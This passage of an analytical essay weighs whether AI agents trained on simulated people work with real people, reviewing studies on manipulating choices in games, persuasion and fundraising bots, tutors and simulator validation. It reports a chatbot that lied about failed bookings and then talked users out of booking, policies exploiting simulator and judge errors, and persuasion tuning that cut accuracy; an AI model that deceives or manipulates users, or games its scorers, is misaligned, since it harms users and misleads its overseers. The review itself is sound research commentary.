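A more cautious developer can rate each script by the lowest score any simulator gives it, or subtract points where the simulators' scores differ. This makes the simulators' errors harder to exploit, because a bad script has to score well on all of them. It also penalises good new approaches, because the scores are likely to differ most for things nobody has tried.

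Another remedy is to vary the simulated people by adding randomness or using several different models. Variation helped in Doom and in *LOGIGEN*. At the highest temperature, however, the Doom agent's score in the real game fell from 1,092 to 753, though it varied less from game to game. The right amount of variation is hard to know without testing in the real environment.

Variation of the right kind doesn't always help either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents that use software tools with "weak" simulated users, who are less helpful than the ideal users in most training. On one benchmark, these agents did no better with weak users than other agents did. Their performance dropped less between more helpful users and weak ones, but only because they did worse with the more helpful users. The paper attributes the problem to agents losing track of what a task needs and what is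 still missing, and it had to train them separately to keep track.

Developers can also keep the policy close to human behaviour, as Hafner and colleagues did when they penalised Dreamer 4 for straying from its imitation of human players. This reduces the part of the error that comes from the distance between the new policy and the records, but it may also rule out the better policies the search was meant to find. A policy restricted to the 50 recorded fundraising scripts, for example, could never use the 60% script.

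How much a developer gives up depends on how they measure closeness to the records. A penalty on unusual conversations would rule out the 60% script, but a penalty on unusual messages would allow it if each of its messages appears somewhere in the records. Penalizing only unusual messages is safe only if the effect of each message doesn't depend on the others.

Shorter simulated conversations also limit how much error can build up. At an error of 20% per turn, the gap can reach 49 points after three turns and 89 after ten. According to the survey, this is why some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time, each time starting from a recorded situation. But a policy trained only on short exchanges needs some other way to learn whether an early favour helps months later, so the method suits a sales call better than a long working relationship.

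When the weakness is in the score, developers can train with one set of judges and test with another, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does. This can reveal that a policy has learned to get high scores from a particular judge, but not that it has learned to exploit a preference all the judges share.

Judges can also remove harmful conversations from the training data, but Williams and colleagues found that this sometimes changed the manipulation without ending it. After they filtered out conversations in which the chatbot lied about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer overconfident about its safety.

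Dann and colleagues propose repairing the simulator instead of restraining the policy. In their game, one player looks for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real results, and the other changes the simulator to close that gap. In a simple control task, this reduced prediction errors in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained purely in the repaired simulator did nearly as well as possible in the real environment. The method collects real data where a policy could exploit the simulator, which is far more efficient than collecting it everywhere. For a simulator of people, though, finding those places would mean testing policies suspected of exploiting the simulator on real people.

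## Does skill learned on simulated people work on real people?

The theoretical bounds on simulator error are too loose to settle whether practice on simulated people is useful. The direct test is to train a policy in simulation and then try it on real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* points out that earlier work usually tested an assistant with the same kind of simulated user it had practised on. The trials that did include real people range from simple tasks, such as choosing between two squares, to open-ended ones, such as asking for a donation.

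### Steering people with a ten-cell simulator

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained policies to manipulate people in three small tasks. In one, a person chooses between two squares 100 times, and a choice may earn a smiley face worth one cent. Before each choice, the policy sets which squares would pay. It is trained to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. But it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't simply give the target more rewards.

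The simulator was a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of past choices and rewards. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted it to existing records of 484 people doing the task without an adversary. They trained the adversary on this network and then tested it on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% in simulation and an expected 50% without steering. About three quarters of the simulated effect therefore carried over to real people.

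The adversary worked mainly by hiding rewards. It rewarded choices of the target early on, until the person had settled on it, and then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. One simulated person tended to go back to the target right after trying the other square and getting no reward. The adversary assigned rewards to the other square on those return choices, so the person didn't see them.

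This result is hard to reconcile with the skill version of the objection. The networks that Dezfouli and colleagues considered had between 3 and 10 memory cells, far too few for a general understanding of people. The result also meets the test for refuting the coverage version, though only on a tiny scale. The adversary found a tactic that nobody in the records had used, the simulator predicted roughly how people would respond, and new people responded that way.

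Fitting the simulator to human data did matter, however. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. This adversary got the formula to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. A simulator based on a textbook theory of learning would therefore have taught mostly the wrong tactics.

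The second task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, and it couldn't see how the person was responding. It trained on a simulator fitted to 770 people, who had made more mistakes with rare shapes as the task went on. It learned to put more of the rare shapes towards the end. When it was tested on 139 new people, they made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The difference is statistically clear but small.

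The third task, a trust game, is the most social. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and can send any part to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit. To build the simulator, Dezfouli and colleagues recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% at random.

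One adversary practised earning as much as possible. It learned to return a lot in the early rounds, cut its repayments sharply once the investor trusted it, and return nothing in the last round. With 209 new people, it earned significantly more than the random trustee did. Another adversary practised making the two players' earnings equal, and with 155 new people it left a significantly smaller gap than the random trustee did. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

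Winning someone's trust in order to exploit it is a social skill, and no trustee in the records did this on purpose. Ten repayments with five options each make about 9.8 million possible sequences, and the 232 investors saw at most 232 of them. But the repayments were random, so each option appeared about 46 times in every round. The simulator could therefore learn how people react to each repayment and combine those reactions, much as a donor simulator could combine the effects of messages that appeared separately in its data.

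The data version of the objection is slightly stronger here, because the researchers had to collect those 232 games. But direct practice on real people would have taken far more. The adversary trained for at least 200,000 iterations, which is at least 20,000 games if each iteration was one round.

### Cooking and diplomacy

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that practised with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with people. Agents that practised with a model fitted to recordings of human players worked better with people. Unlike a Go player, a cook has to coordinate with a partner, who may take a longer route or block the doorway.

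Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. It used a model based on records of human games to predict the other players' moves, planned its own moves from those predictions, and wrote messages to suit its plans. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

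Cicero shows that planning against a model of people can work in a long game against opponents who have good reason to be suspicious. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because its planning considered only how messages related to the current turn's moves and ignored how they might affect relationships later in the game. It also learned to write messages mainly by imitating human players.

### A policy that outdid its own simulator

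A direct test of the skill version would use the same model as both the simulator and the rival to beat. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) came close to this in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations*. They had GPT-3.5 invent a range of people, write conversations in which an adviser tried to help each one, with or without success, and then revise the conversations against a list of criteria. GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, was trained on the revised conversations by reinforcement learning, without any recordings of real advisers.

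Twelve people then talked to both models three times for each of two tasks. The model had to explain a reinforcement learning concept at the right level for the listener in one task and recommend holiday activities in the other. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| | Teaching: GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
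| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 was instructed to find out about the user, and it tended to do this with a long questionnaire. The trained GPT-2 asked one easy question at a time and built on the answers. So GPT-3.5 could write conversations that trained another model to advise people well, even though it advised people less well itself. This suggests that simulating people and dealing with them are different skills.

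The result is less convincing because only twelve people took part, and they rated the teaching without taking a test on what they had learned. GPT-3.5 also wrote much longer messages, averaging 118 tokens against 43 in a simulated version of the travel task, so some of the difference in satisfaction may reflect a preference for short replies.

The criteria also brought in human knowledge. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the imagined users often announced their needs before anyone asked, so one criterion required them to reveal these gradually. Real people do the same, which makes asking them questions worthwhile. A defender of the skill version can therefore say that the researchers supplied some of the social understanding, but this took much less understanding than the skill they were trying to teach. Most adults know that people don't volunteer everything, and few of them are good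 teachers or travel agents.

It's less clear that reinforcement learning, rather than imitation of the imagined advisers, made the difference. To compare the two, the researchers themselves played difficult users, such as someone who overestimates their own knowledge, and participants rated the transcripts. In teaching, the reinforcement-learning version scored 3.7 for satisfaction, against 1.8 for a version that imitated all the conversations and 1.6 for one that imitated only the successful ones. The gap is large, but the researchers chose situations where they expected imitation to fail.

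Hong and colleagues also ran the travel task with 50 simulated users. The trained GPT-2 eventually recommended the right activity to 86% of them, and GPT-3.5 to 82%. The researchers explain that simulated users were easier because they often said plainly what they enjoyed, while real people who are unsure give vague answers. An easy simulator usually makes a policy look better than it is, but this one made GPT-2's advantage over GPT-3.5 look much smaller than it was with real people.

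### Role-played users and real ones

Hong and colleagues used only one simulator, so their trial can't show how much the choice of simulator matters. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* varied only the simulator, training copies of the same small assistant with the same method and judges. One copy practised with a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another practised with the same language model after further training on the users' side of WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots.

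They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants and chose the better one. In the table, the judges' scores are out of 100, and a 50% win rate would mean practice made no difference.

| Simulated user | Judges' score before practice | Judges' score after practice | Win rate over the original assistant with real people |
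|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model trained on real users | 60.9 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Each assistant improved by at least 20 points with the simulator it had practised on, but the one that practised with the role-playing model did no better with people than before. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so practice may have helped a little or done slight harm. For the other assistant, the interval is 54.3% to 61.8%. A developer who looked only at the simulator scores would have expected both to do better with people.

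Participants often described the assistant that had practised with the role-playing model as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They were more likely to call the other assistant natural and attentive to context. In an automated test on real users' requests, the other assistant's lead was largest in creative writing. The two didn't differ significantly in mathematics or coding, which depend more on getting the right answer than on the user.

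Replacing the role-player with newer and larger models also brought no significant gain on the same automated test. A larger simulator did help when it had trained on real users. An assistant that practised with a 7-billion-parameter version beat the original 67.9% of the time, and one that practised with a 32-billion-parameter version beat it 75.0% of the time.

These results support one part of the data version, that the simulator needs human data. Pretraining and a role-playing prompt weren't enough without a large amount of data from real users. But that data already existed in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, and the assistant never practised with a real person. The data version is therefore wrong that someone has to collect human data again for each new skill.

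#### A role-player that did work

An earlier trial had a better result with a role-playing simulator. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Then 201 people wrote documents of the same three kinds with the trained assistant, the original, or the original prompted to ask more questions. The trained assistant raised average satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 56.9% rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10, against 39.3% for the original. People using the prompted version took longer than those using the trained assistant and complained that it kept repeating its questions.

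The two studies differ in several ways, and neither shows which difference matters. One difference is the scoring. Wu and colleagues rewarded the assistant partly for how closely the finished document matched a real article, and partly for being brief and engaging the user. The assistant could therefore learn useful habits, such as asking about tone before writing, even if the simulated user was unrealistic. They also judged each reply by simulating only a few turns ahead, which gives the simulator's errors less time to add up. A developer could easily test whether the scoring matters by swapping the two studies' methods and seeing which assistant people prefer.

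#### Can a measure of realism replace the trial?

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers with the same customer-service agent. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers and with as many as 77.8% of simulated ones. The study didn't train an agent in simulation, but its measurements help explain why practice with a role-player can fail, since an assistant that practises only with customers like GPT-4o's gets little experience of curt or impatient people.

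A developer may not be able to pick the best simulator by measuring how closely it resembles people, though doing so would save a lot of money. On this study's index of resemblance, UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' chat messages, scored 62.0 out of 100, while GPT-4o role-playing a user scored 71.2. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A developer who relied on the index would have chosen GPT-4o, but in the writing trial a simulator built much like UserLM-8B produced a better assistant than the role-player did.

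The two findings don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agent success rates with UserLM-8B and similar models to those models' trouble following complicated role-playing instructions. That trouble matters more when simulating a customer with a specific booking to change than when simulating someone writing a blog post. Still, a simulator's rank on an index doesn't guarantee what a policy will learn from it.

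### Asking for money

Of these trials, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) comes closest to the fundraiser example. It started from 1,017 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to Save the Children. A language model read each full conversation, then picked out a weak message and suggested a better one. A simulator trained on the recorded conversations continued the conversation from the new message, and another model estimated the donation. The researchers had found that models without training on these conversations were too agreeable. They also trained a second simulator on the least successful quarter of the conversations to supply enough difficult donors.

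The researchers trained the policy on both real and simulated conversations. They then tested it and several alternatives on 15 people, who could keep whatever they didn't donate, and on simulated donors played by GPT-3.5.

| Persuader | Average donation from people | Average donation from simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the simulator | $0.57 | $0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 with a list of persuasion strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
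| Policy trained on conversations GPT-3.5 invented | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Imitation of the most successful quarter of human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |

The policy's lead over GPT-3.5 was 45 cents in simulation and 6 cents with real people. Each persuader had at most 45 conversations with people, and donations varied so much that the standard error of the 6-cent difference is at least 13 cents, so the trial can't show whether the policy was better than GPT-3.5. Reliably detecting a true 6-cent difference would take roughly 1,600 conversations per persuader.

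A 45-cent lead, however, would probably have been visible even in a trial this small. The researchers think the lead was larger in simulation because half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, and the policy was especially good at answering doubts that made other persuaders give up. If they are right, the simulator may have portrayed sceptics fairly accurately and erred only in how many it included. A developer who knew the real mix of donors could correct that by changing the simulated mix to match.

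The comparison with imitation is more promising. The policy raised 26 cents more from people than the model that imitated successful human persuaders, a difference of at most about two standard errors. This fits the idea that practice can make a policy more persuasive than the people in the records, but 15 participants aren't enough to establish it.

More recent persuasion training has produced larger gains in simulation. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small model that fully persuaded 52.5% of simulated listeners, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model they tried. When they changed the model playing the listener, the success rate ranged from 45% to 75%. They tested the trained model only on simulated listeners and say its effect on people is an open question. Because the result depends so much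 on which model plays the listener, none of these percentages is a good forecast for people.

### Tutors without students

Teaching should be easier to test than persuasion, because a student can take an exam. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a chess tutor with a simulated player based on real games from the website Lichess. The tutor explained a real player's mistake, the simulated player chose a new move, and a chess program scored the improvement. Eight competitive players then rated the tutor's explanations, giving 74 sets of ratings.

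They found no misleading factual errors in 90.5% of the explanations, compared with 75.7% for the same tutor without this practice and 71.6% for one that had practised with GPT-5.4 playing the student. The last two figures differ by only three explanations out of 74, so that difference may be chance. The new tutor also scored slightly higher for the quality of its guidance, at 3.31 out of 5, compared with 2.99 for the tutor without practice and 3.08 for the one that had practised with GPT-5.4.

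It's uncertain how much of this came from the simulated player. Yang and colleagues also penalized their tutor for misdescribing the board and for departing from the intended teaching style, which they didn't do with the other tutors. These penalties could explain much of its lead in accuracy. They were based on the simulator's internal representations, so the simulator did help, but by scoring explanations rather than by simulating a student.

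The simulated player also wasn't trained on records of how real players respond to advice. Each training example contained a real mistake, advice written by a language model, and then the move a chess program recommended. The training therefore built in the assumption that players who receive good advice find the right move. The trial would have needed to test that assumption, but experts only rated the explanations, and nobody measured whether learners played better afterwards.

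Research on AI tutors often leaves this question open. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviews the field and finds that human studies sometimes show real learning gains, but that there is little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained on a simulated student's answers and names the absence of real students as the work's most significant limitation.

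### Length, stakes and openness

All the conversation trials measured results within a single session. The document-writing sessions in Wu and colleagues' trial were among the longest, at an average of 28 minutes including breaks. Even within a session, the choice of simulator seems to matter more as the conversation gets longer. When the two kinds of assistant from the WildChat experiment talked to the simulator trained on real users, the gap between them grew with each turn. When they talked to a role-playing simulator, the gap stayed flat, which would have hidden the problem. With real people, the better assistant's win rate also tended to rise over the conversation. This is what the theory predicts if small errors about users add up, and it makes extrapolating from a half-hour chat to a working relationship risky.

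The stakes were low, too. Dezfouli and colleagues paid participants 40 cents plus a cent for each smiley face or unit earned, and the charity trial put $2 at risk. In the writing trials, participants lost little more than time from a bad reply. Cicero's opponents had the strongest reasons to resist, but they were only playing a game. People deciding about their savings or their job would probably take longer, check what they were told and ask someone they trust. A simulator based on low-stakes records has little information about this behavior.

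How open the interaction is matters most for the coverage version of the objection. In the trust game, a trustee has five possible repayments, so a few hundred people were enough to cover them all, and the policy could safely combine them into strategies nobody had tried. No experiment can cover everything a fundraiser might say. In the open conversations, the trained policies mostly learned habits that a good human adviser already has, such as asking one question at a time, checking what the user wants and answering doubts instead of giving up. Those habits are useful, and some policies applied them more consistently than the models they learned from. But none of these open-conversation trials shows a policy discovering a way to influence people that skilled humans don't already use.

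## What must still come from real people and institutions?

Much of the social skill that people worry about is exercised inside organisations and over longer periods than a single conversation. Reed gives two reasons why practice in simulation can't produce it. First, a developer can't tell whether a skill has improved without testing it in the world. Second, some of the information a simulator would need doesn't exist until people act. Reed calls the second reason more fundamental and more speculative.

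### Can a developer tell whether a skill has improved?

Reed's evidence comes from software, where checking ought to be easy. SWE-bench tests programming ability by having models fix bugs in real programs. Reed says the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept. If a lab can't trust its grader for code, Reed argues, it has little hope of learning from a test score whether its next model would be better at becoming president of the United States.

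The writing trial with 283 people supports Reed. Both assistants improved by similar amounts with their simulated users, but only one was clearly better with people.

Finding this out didn't take much real testing, though. About 300 independent comparisons are enough to distinguish a true win rate of 58% from 50% four times out of five. So the strength of Reed's argument depends on how often real outcomes occur. A charity can get thousands of responses to an appeal in a day, but a presidential election has one winner every four years, and no lab could observe enough of them to tell a skilled candidate from a lucky one.

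Reed also argues that most text about a task is advice or commentary, not a record of someone doing it, and compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed makes an exception for tasks that people carry out in text. Persuading someone by message qualifies because the chat log records the whole exchange. But a year of manoeuvring inside a ministry isn't carried out in text, and the memoirs and minutes it produces are mostly commentary.

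A commenter at Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, replied to an earlier essay by suggesting that labs could train models on research results they can measure at a small scale. The commenter pointed out that many current abilities already come from generalising fairly far. The equivalent for social skill would be to train on one-hour negotiations and hope that the skill carries over to year-long ones. None of the trials with people has tested whether it does. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's blog doubted that a good test of social reasoning would stay difficult for AI for long, but that doesn't explain how anyone would make a good test without real outcomes to check it against.

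Reed's argument also assumes that contact with the world teaches people a skill. The evidence from persuasion is mixed. The latest version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations moved opinions by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for members of the public who had done well in a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance. Canvassers probably talk more than they type, so some of their experience may not have carried over to text chat. Still, thousands of real conversations had not made them unusually persuasive in this setting.

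### Information that doesn't exist yet

Reed's other argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people, who often can't put it into words. In *Competition as a discovery procedure*, a 1968 lecture published in English in 2002, he added that competition, like a race whose winner isn't known in advance, uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused.

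Reed applies this to simulation. People reveal what they want by how they behave in a market, so data about their choices don't exist until someone offers them a product. On this view, even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't produce those data. Reed compares the problem to preparing alone for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. Reed plans for weeks, but the predictions are usually worthless within five minutes of play.

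Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply to Hayek's 1945 argument by saying that AI can turn local knowledge into something a distant organisation can store and copy. A shopkeeper once knew better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now learn such things by analysing its sales records centrally. AI can also use transcripts and recordings of experts' work to extract skills the experts can't describe.

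This weakens the data version of the objection, because it means some tacit knowledge can be collected. But Walmart owns its sales records, while a lab that wants to simulate a ministry would have to get the ministry's files. The reply also covers only knowledge that somebody already has. It doesn't answer the 1968 argument, which Reed relies on.

That argument has a different weakness, which is that people's replies to a new appeal can be predictable before those replies exist. Dezfouli and colleagues' simulator predicted roughly how new investors would respond to sequences of repayments that nobody had tried, because those responses depended on habits that showed up in the records. Prediction fails when the outcome depends on something that left no trace in the records, or when a small error about one person changes the whole outcome. Both problems are common in institutions.

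### A permit and a coalition

Compare an application for a building permit with negotiations between five parties to form a government.

Suppose a planning office decides 2,000 applications a year under written rules, keeps every file and gives reasons for each refusal. The office is in some ways easier to simulate than a single donor, who has no published rules and doesn't have to treat similar requests alike. If the office approves 60% of a certain kind of application, 2,000 files are enough to estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. One official's bad mood has little effect on the rate over so many cases, and applicants can appeal against an odd decision.

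The files will leave some things out, such as an unwritten rule that a certain deputy must see every application first. An applicant may discover that rule only when an application comes back from the wrong desk. Errors also add up from desk to desk, as they do from turn to turn in a conversation, but a simulator that is right 95% of the time at each of four desks still gets all four right about 81% of the time, which may be accurate enough for practice.

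The coalition has far fewer precedents. A country that votes every four years holds 20 elections in 80 years, and many of the parties and leaders from the early ones will be gone. Each party also hides the least it would accept. Its public statements are part of the bargaining, so the records may be misleading as well as incomplete.

The parties' decisions also depend on one another. Suppose the first of five parties will join any coalition, the second will join once one other party has, the third once two have, and so on. All five end up in government. If the second party instead needs two others to join before it does, the first party joins and nobody follows. A simulator that underestimated the second party's requirement by just one party would therefore predict a five-party government when the real negotiations would collapse. Errors of this size would partly average out over a long series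 of permit applications, but the coalition is negotiated only once.

People may also change their behaviour once they recognise a strategy. Suppose a policy learns that permit applications citing a particular old case nearly always succeed. The first ten may get through, but by the two-hundredth, officials will probably have noticed, and they may ask their lawyers about the case or rewrite the form. Records from before the policy existed can't show this reaction, because nobody had used the strategy often enough to provoke it. A developer can simulate officials who learn, but has to guess how quickly real ones do. Reed mentions a related possibility, suggested by Herbie Bradley, that the tasks in an economy shift as AI systems take them on.

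Much of what institutions do resembles the permit more than the coalition. Tax offices, benefit offices and public buyers with published scoring rules make many similar decisions. Mergers, senior appointments and political alliances are more like the coalition. So the forecast of slow progress is weakest for routine administration and strongest for high politics.

### What existing records can validate

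A developer with plenty of records may still be unable to tell from them whether a simulator is right. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) proves a result about passively collected data, which a social system produces without anyone designing a trial, such as purchases or web pages.

The simulator in effect completes a table with a row for each person and a column for each appeal. Each cell shows how far that appeal would move that person. The records fill a few cells, and the simulator predicts the rest. The developer tests it by hiding some of the recorded cells and checking its predictions for them. Nickel asks when success on this test is evidence that the simulator's predictions are also accurate for cells nobody has observed.

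The answer depends on how many ways people differ. Suppose an appeal's effect is the person's openness multiplied by the appeal's strength. If one appeal moves Ann by 2 points and another moves her by 4, and the first moves Ben by 3, then the second must move Ben by 6. Now suppose people differ in two ways, such as their openness to facts and their openness to stories. Then, given the same three results, the second appeal could move Ben by any amount.

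The number of these dimensions is the table's rank, *k*. Nickel shows that validation requires at least *k* records for every person and every appeal, counting only records that link them to appeals or people that also meet this condition. If the condition isn't met, infinitely many tables fit the records but differ in the empty cells. Then no method of scoring the simulator on those records can bound its true error, even one that corrects for unrepresentative data.

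Passive data usually do fall short, because a few people and items account for most of the records. Nickel assumes that the number of records per person follows a power law. The expected share of people for whom validation is possible is then at most

*u*(*k*) *k*^(−α)

where α measures how quickly well-recorded people become rare and *u* changes only slowly with *k*. With values that match a well-known set of book ratings, validation could work for everyone at rank 8, but for at most 59% of users at rank 10, 11% at rank 20 and 0.2% at rank 100. Collecting more data of the same kind is a very slow remedy. In a typical system with 10 million items, getting one record of a randomly chosen item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples on average.

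Nickel also tested the idea on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, by fitting 100 different tables of rank 50 to the same data. All reproduced the known ratings almost exactly. On the unknown ratings, two tables typically differed by 23% to 49% of the full range, depending on the pair.

For a simulator of people, this strengthens the coverage version of the circularity objection. The simulator might be right about approaches nobody has tried, but the developer couldn't show this by testing it on old records. Stronger assumptions about people would make the test valid, but Nickel points out that using the same test to check those assumptions would be circular.

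The result depends on assuming very little. It treats every table that fits the records and the rank limit as equally likely, and it treats appeals as bare labels, whereas a language model can use the text of a new appeal to relate it to a similar old one. It also requires accuracy across the whole table, while a developer needs it only for the approaches a policy will use. A good simulator may therefore do much better than the theorem suggests, but someone has to check that it does.

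Nickel's conditions also indicate which new data would help most. A charity with 10,000 records of keen donors hearing popular appeals would probably learn more from 50 conversations in which rarely approached donors hear rarely used appeals than from another 10,000 records of the same kind.

### Reducing real trials without removing them

These results support a middle position, in which most of the learning happens in simulation and a limited number of real trials supply what simulation lacks. There are several ways to combine the two.

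The simplest is calibration. Suppose a developer wants to know a script's real success rate. They try it on *n* real people, simulate the same *n* people, and also simulate a very large number of others. The simulated average may be wrong, but the *n* matched pairs show by roughly how much, so the developer can correct it. Statisticians call this a control variate. With the best correction, the variance of the estimate is about

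(1 − ρ²) σ² / *n*

where σ² is the variance of the real outcomes and ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. Without the simulator, the variance would be σ²/*n*. If ρ is 0.8, 36 real people are as informative as 100 would be without simulation. If ρ is 0.5, it takes 75. The number falls towards zero only as the simulator approaches perfection.

The correlation is high only if the simulator predicts which people will say yes, not just how many. The digital twin study that Gupta reported suggests this is difficult. Calibration also requires the real cases to resemble the ones that matter, so it suits permits and donations but helps little with a coalition that forms only once.

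A policy can also learn about people while dealing with them. For the town whose records don't show whether donors enjoy flattery or resent it, a developer can simulate both kinds of town and train the policy on a mixture. The policy can learn to begin with a small compliment, watch the reply and adjust. It can then use real conversations to work out which kind of town it is in. If each reply points to the right kind 80% of the time, the majority of five replies will be right about 94% of the time.

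Reed considers a stronger form of this idea, in which an AI system learns so quickly that it needs little practice before entering the world, but doubts that a lab could develop such a learner without a realistic range of problems to test it on. Simulation can supply part of that range, but a policy won't learn to check for possibilities that never arise in its practice. If donors in the town hate being thanked in public and no simulated donors do, the policy may keep thanking them publicly. Learning during the interaction also requires quick feedback and mistakes that can be repaired. A permit office may take months to reply, and an insulted coalition partner may leave.

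Another option is to simulate only the parts of a process that the records cover well. For the permit, this could mean simulating the written rules and the clerk who checks forms against them, but not the deputy. A policy could practise until its applications were complete and well argued, and save its few real attempts for learning what the deputy wants. For the coalition, the policy could rehearse a meeting with one party's negotiator without predicting which parties would join. However, the policy may neglect whatever the simulator omits, for example by writing an application that satisfies every rule but irritates the deputy.

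### What real reactions add

A study of political persuasion used real conversations to build a partial simulator of this kind. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then measured how much more participants agreed with the position than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

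The researchers then tried to make two open models, one small and one large, more persuasive. One method was imitation, in which they trained the models further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 real conversations to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. At each turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest.

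The reward model increased the average effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. Imitation added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. In the study's preprint, the effect of the small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. In the fundraising example, too, copying successful conversations helped much less than choosing between options by their predicted results.

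For the leading models of the time, the gain was only 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar to give the reward model much choice. The reward model was also limited to choosing among replies the persuader had already generated, so the method was unlikely to find a radically new strategy.

The reward model predicts the effect of a conversation without simulating the rest of it. It was also trained to predict the person's next message, but mainly to keep it from fitting the data too closely. It still reflected what its builders chose to measure. They selected replies for persuasiveness alone, and the share of accurate claims from the open models fell by 2.22 percentage points.

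These gains show how much training on real reactions helps compared with no training on reactions. They don't show how much of the benefit simulated people could have provided, because the study didn't train a reward model on them. One set of 56,283 real conversations was enough to improve several models across hundreds of political positions, and all three experiments took place between December 2024 and May 2025. The data version of the objection is right that the reward model needed real people, but this didn't make progress slow.

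One finding from real people was even easier to reuse, because anyone can add it to a prompt as a single instruction. The researchers tested eight instructions for how to persuade over thousands of conversations. The best one, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence, added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, about as much as the reward model added to the open models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later gave the same strategy to newer models, which used it to beat the debaters and canvassers at changing opinions.

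Companies whose chatbots already talk to hundreds of millions of people a week could collect far more conversations than this, although ordinary chats rarely include a measure of whether someone has changed their mind. Reed concludes that AI systems must learn from deployment. That is less reassuring for conversation than for institutions, because much of the deployment in conversation has already happened.

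Lasting influence is harder to learn from such data, because the reward model learned from opinions that people reported immediately after talking to an AI. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their own participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Their AI fundraiser's effect on a new decision to donate was undetectable after about four and a half months. To train for lasting persuasion, a developer would need results like these and would have to wait months for them.
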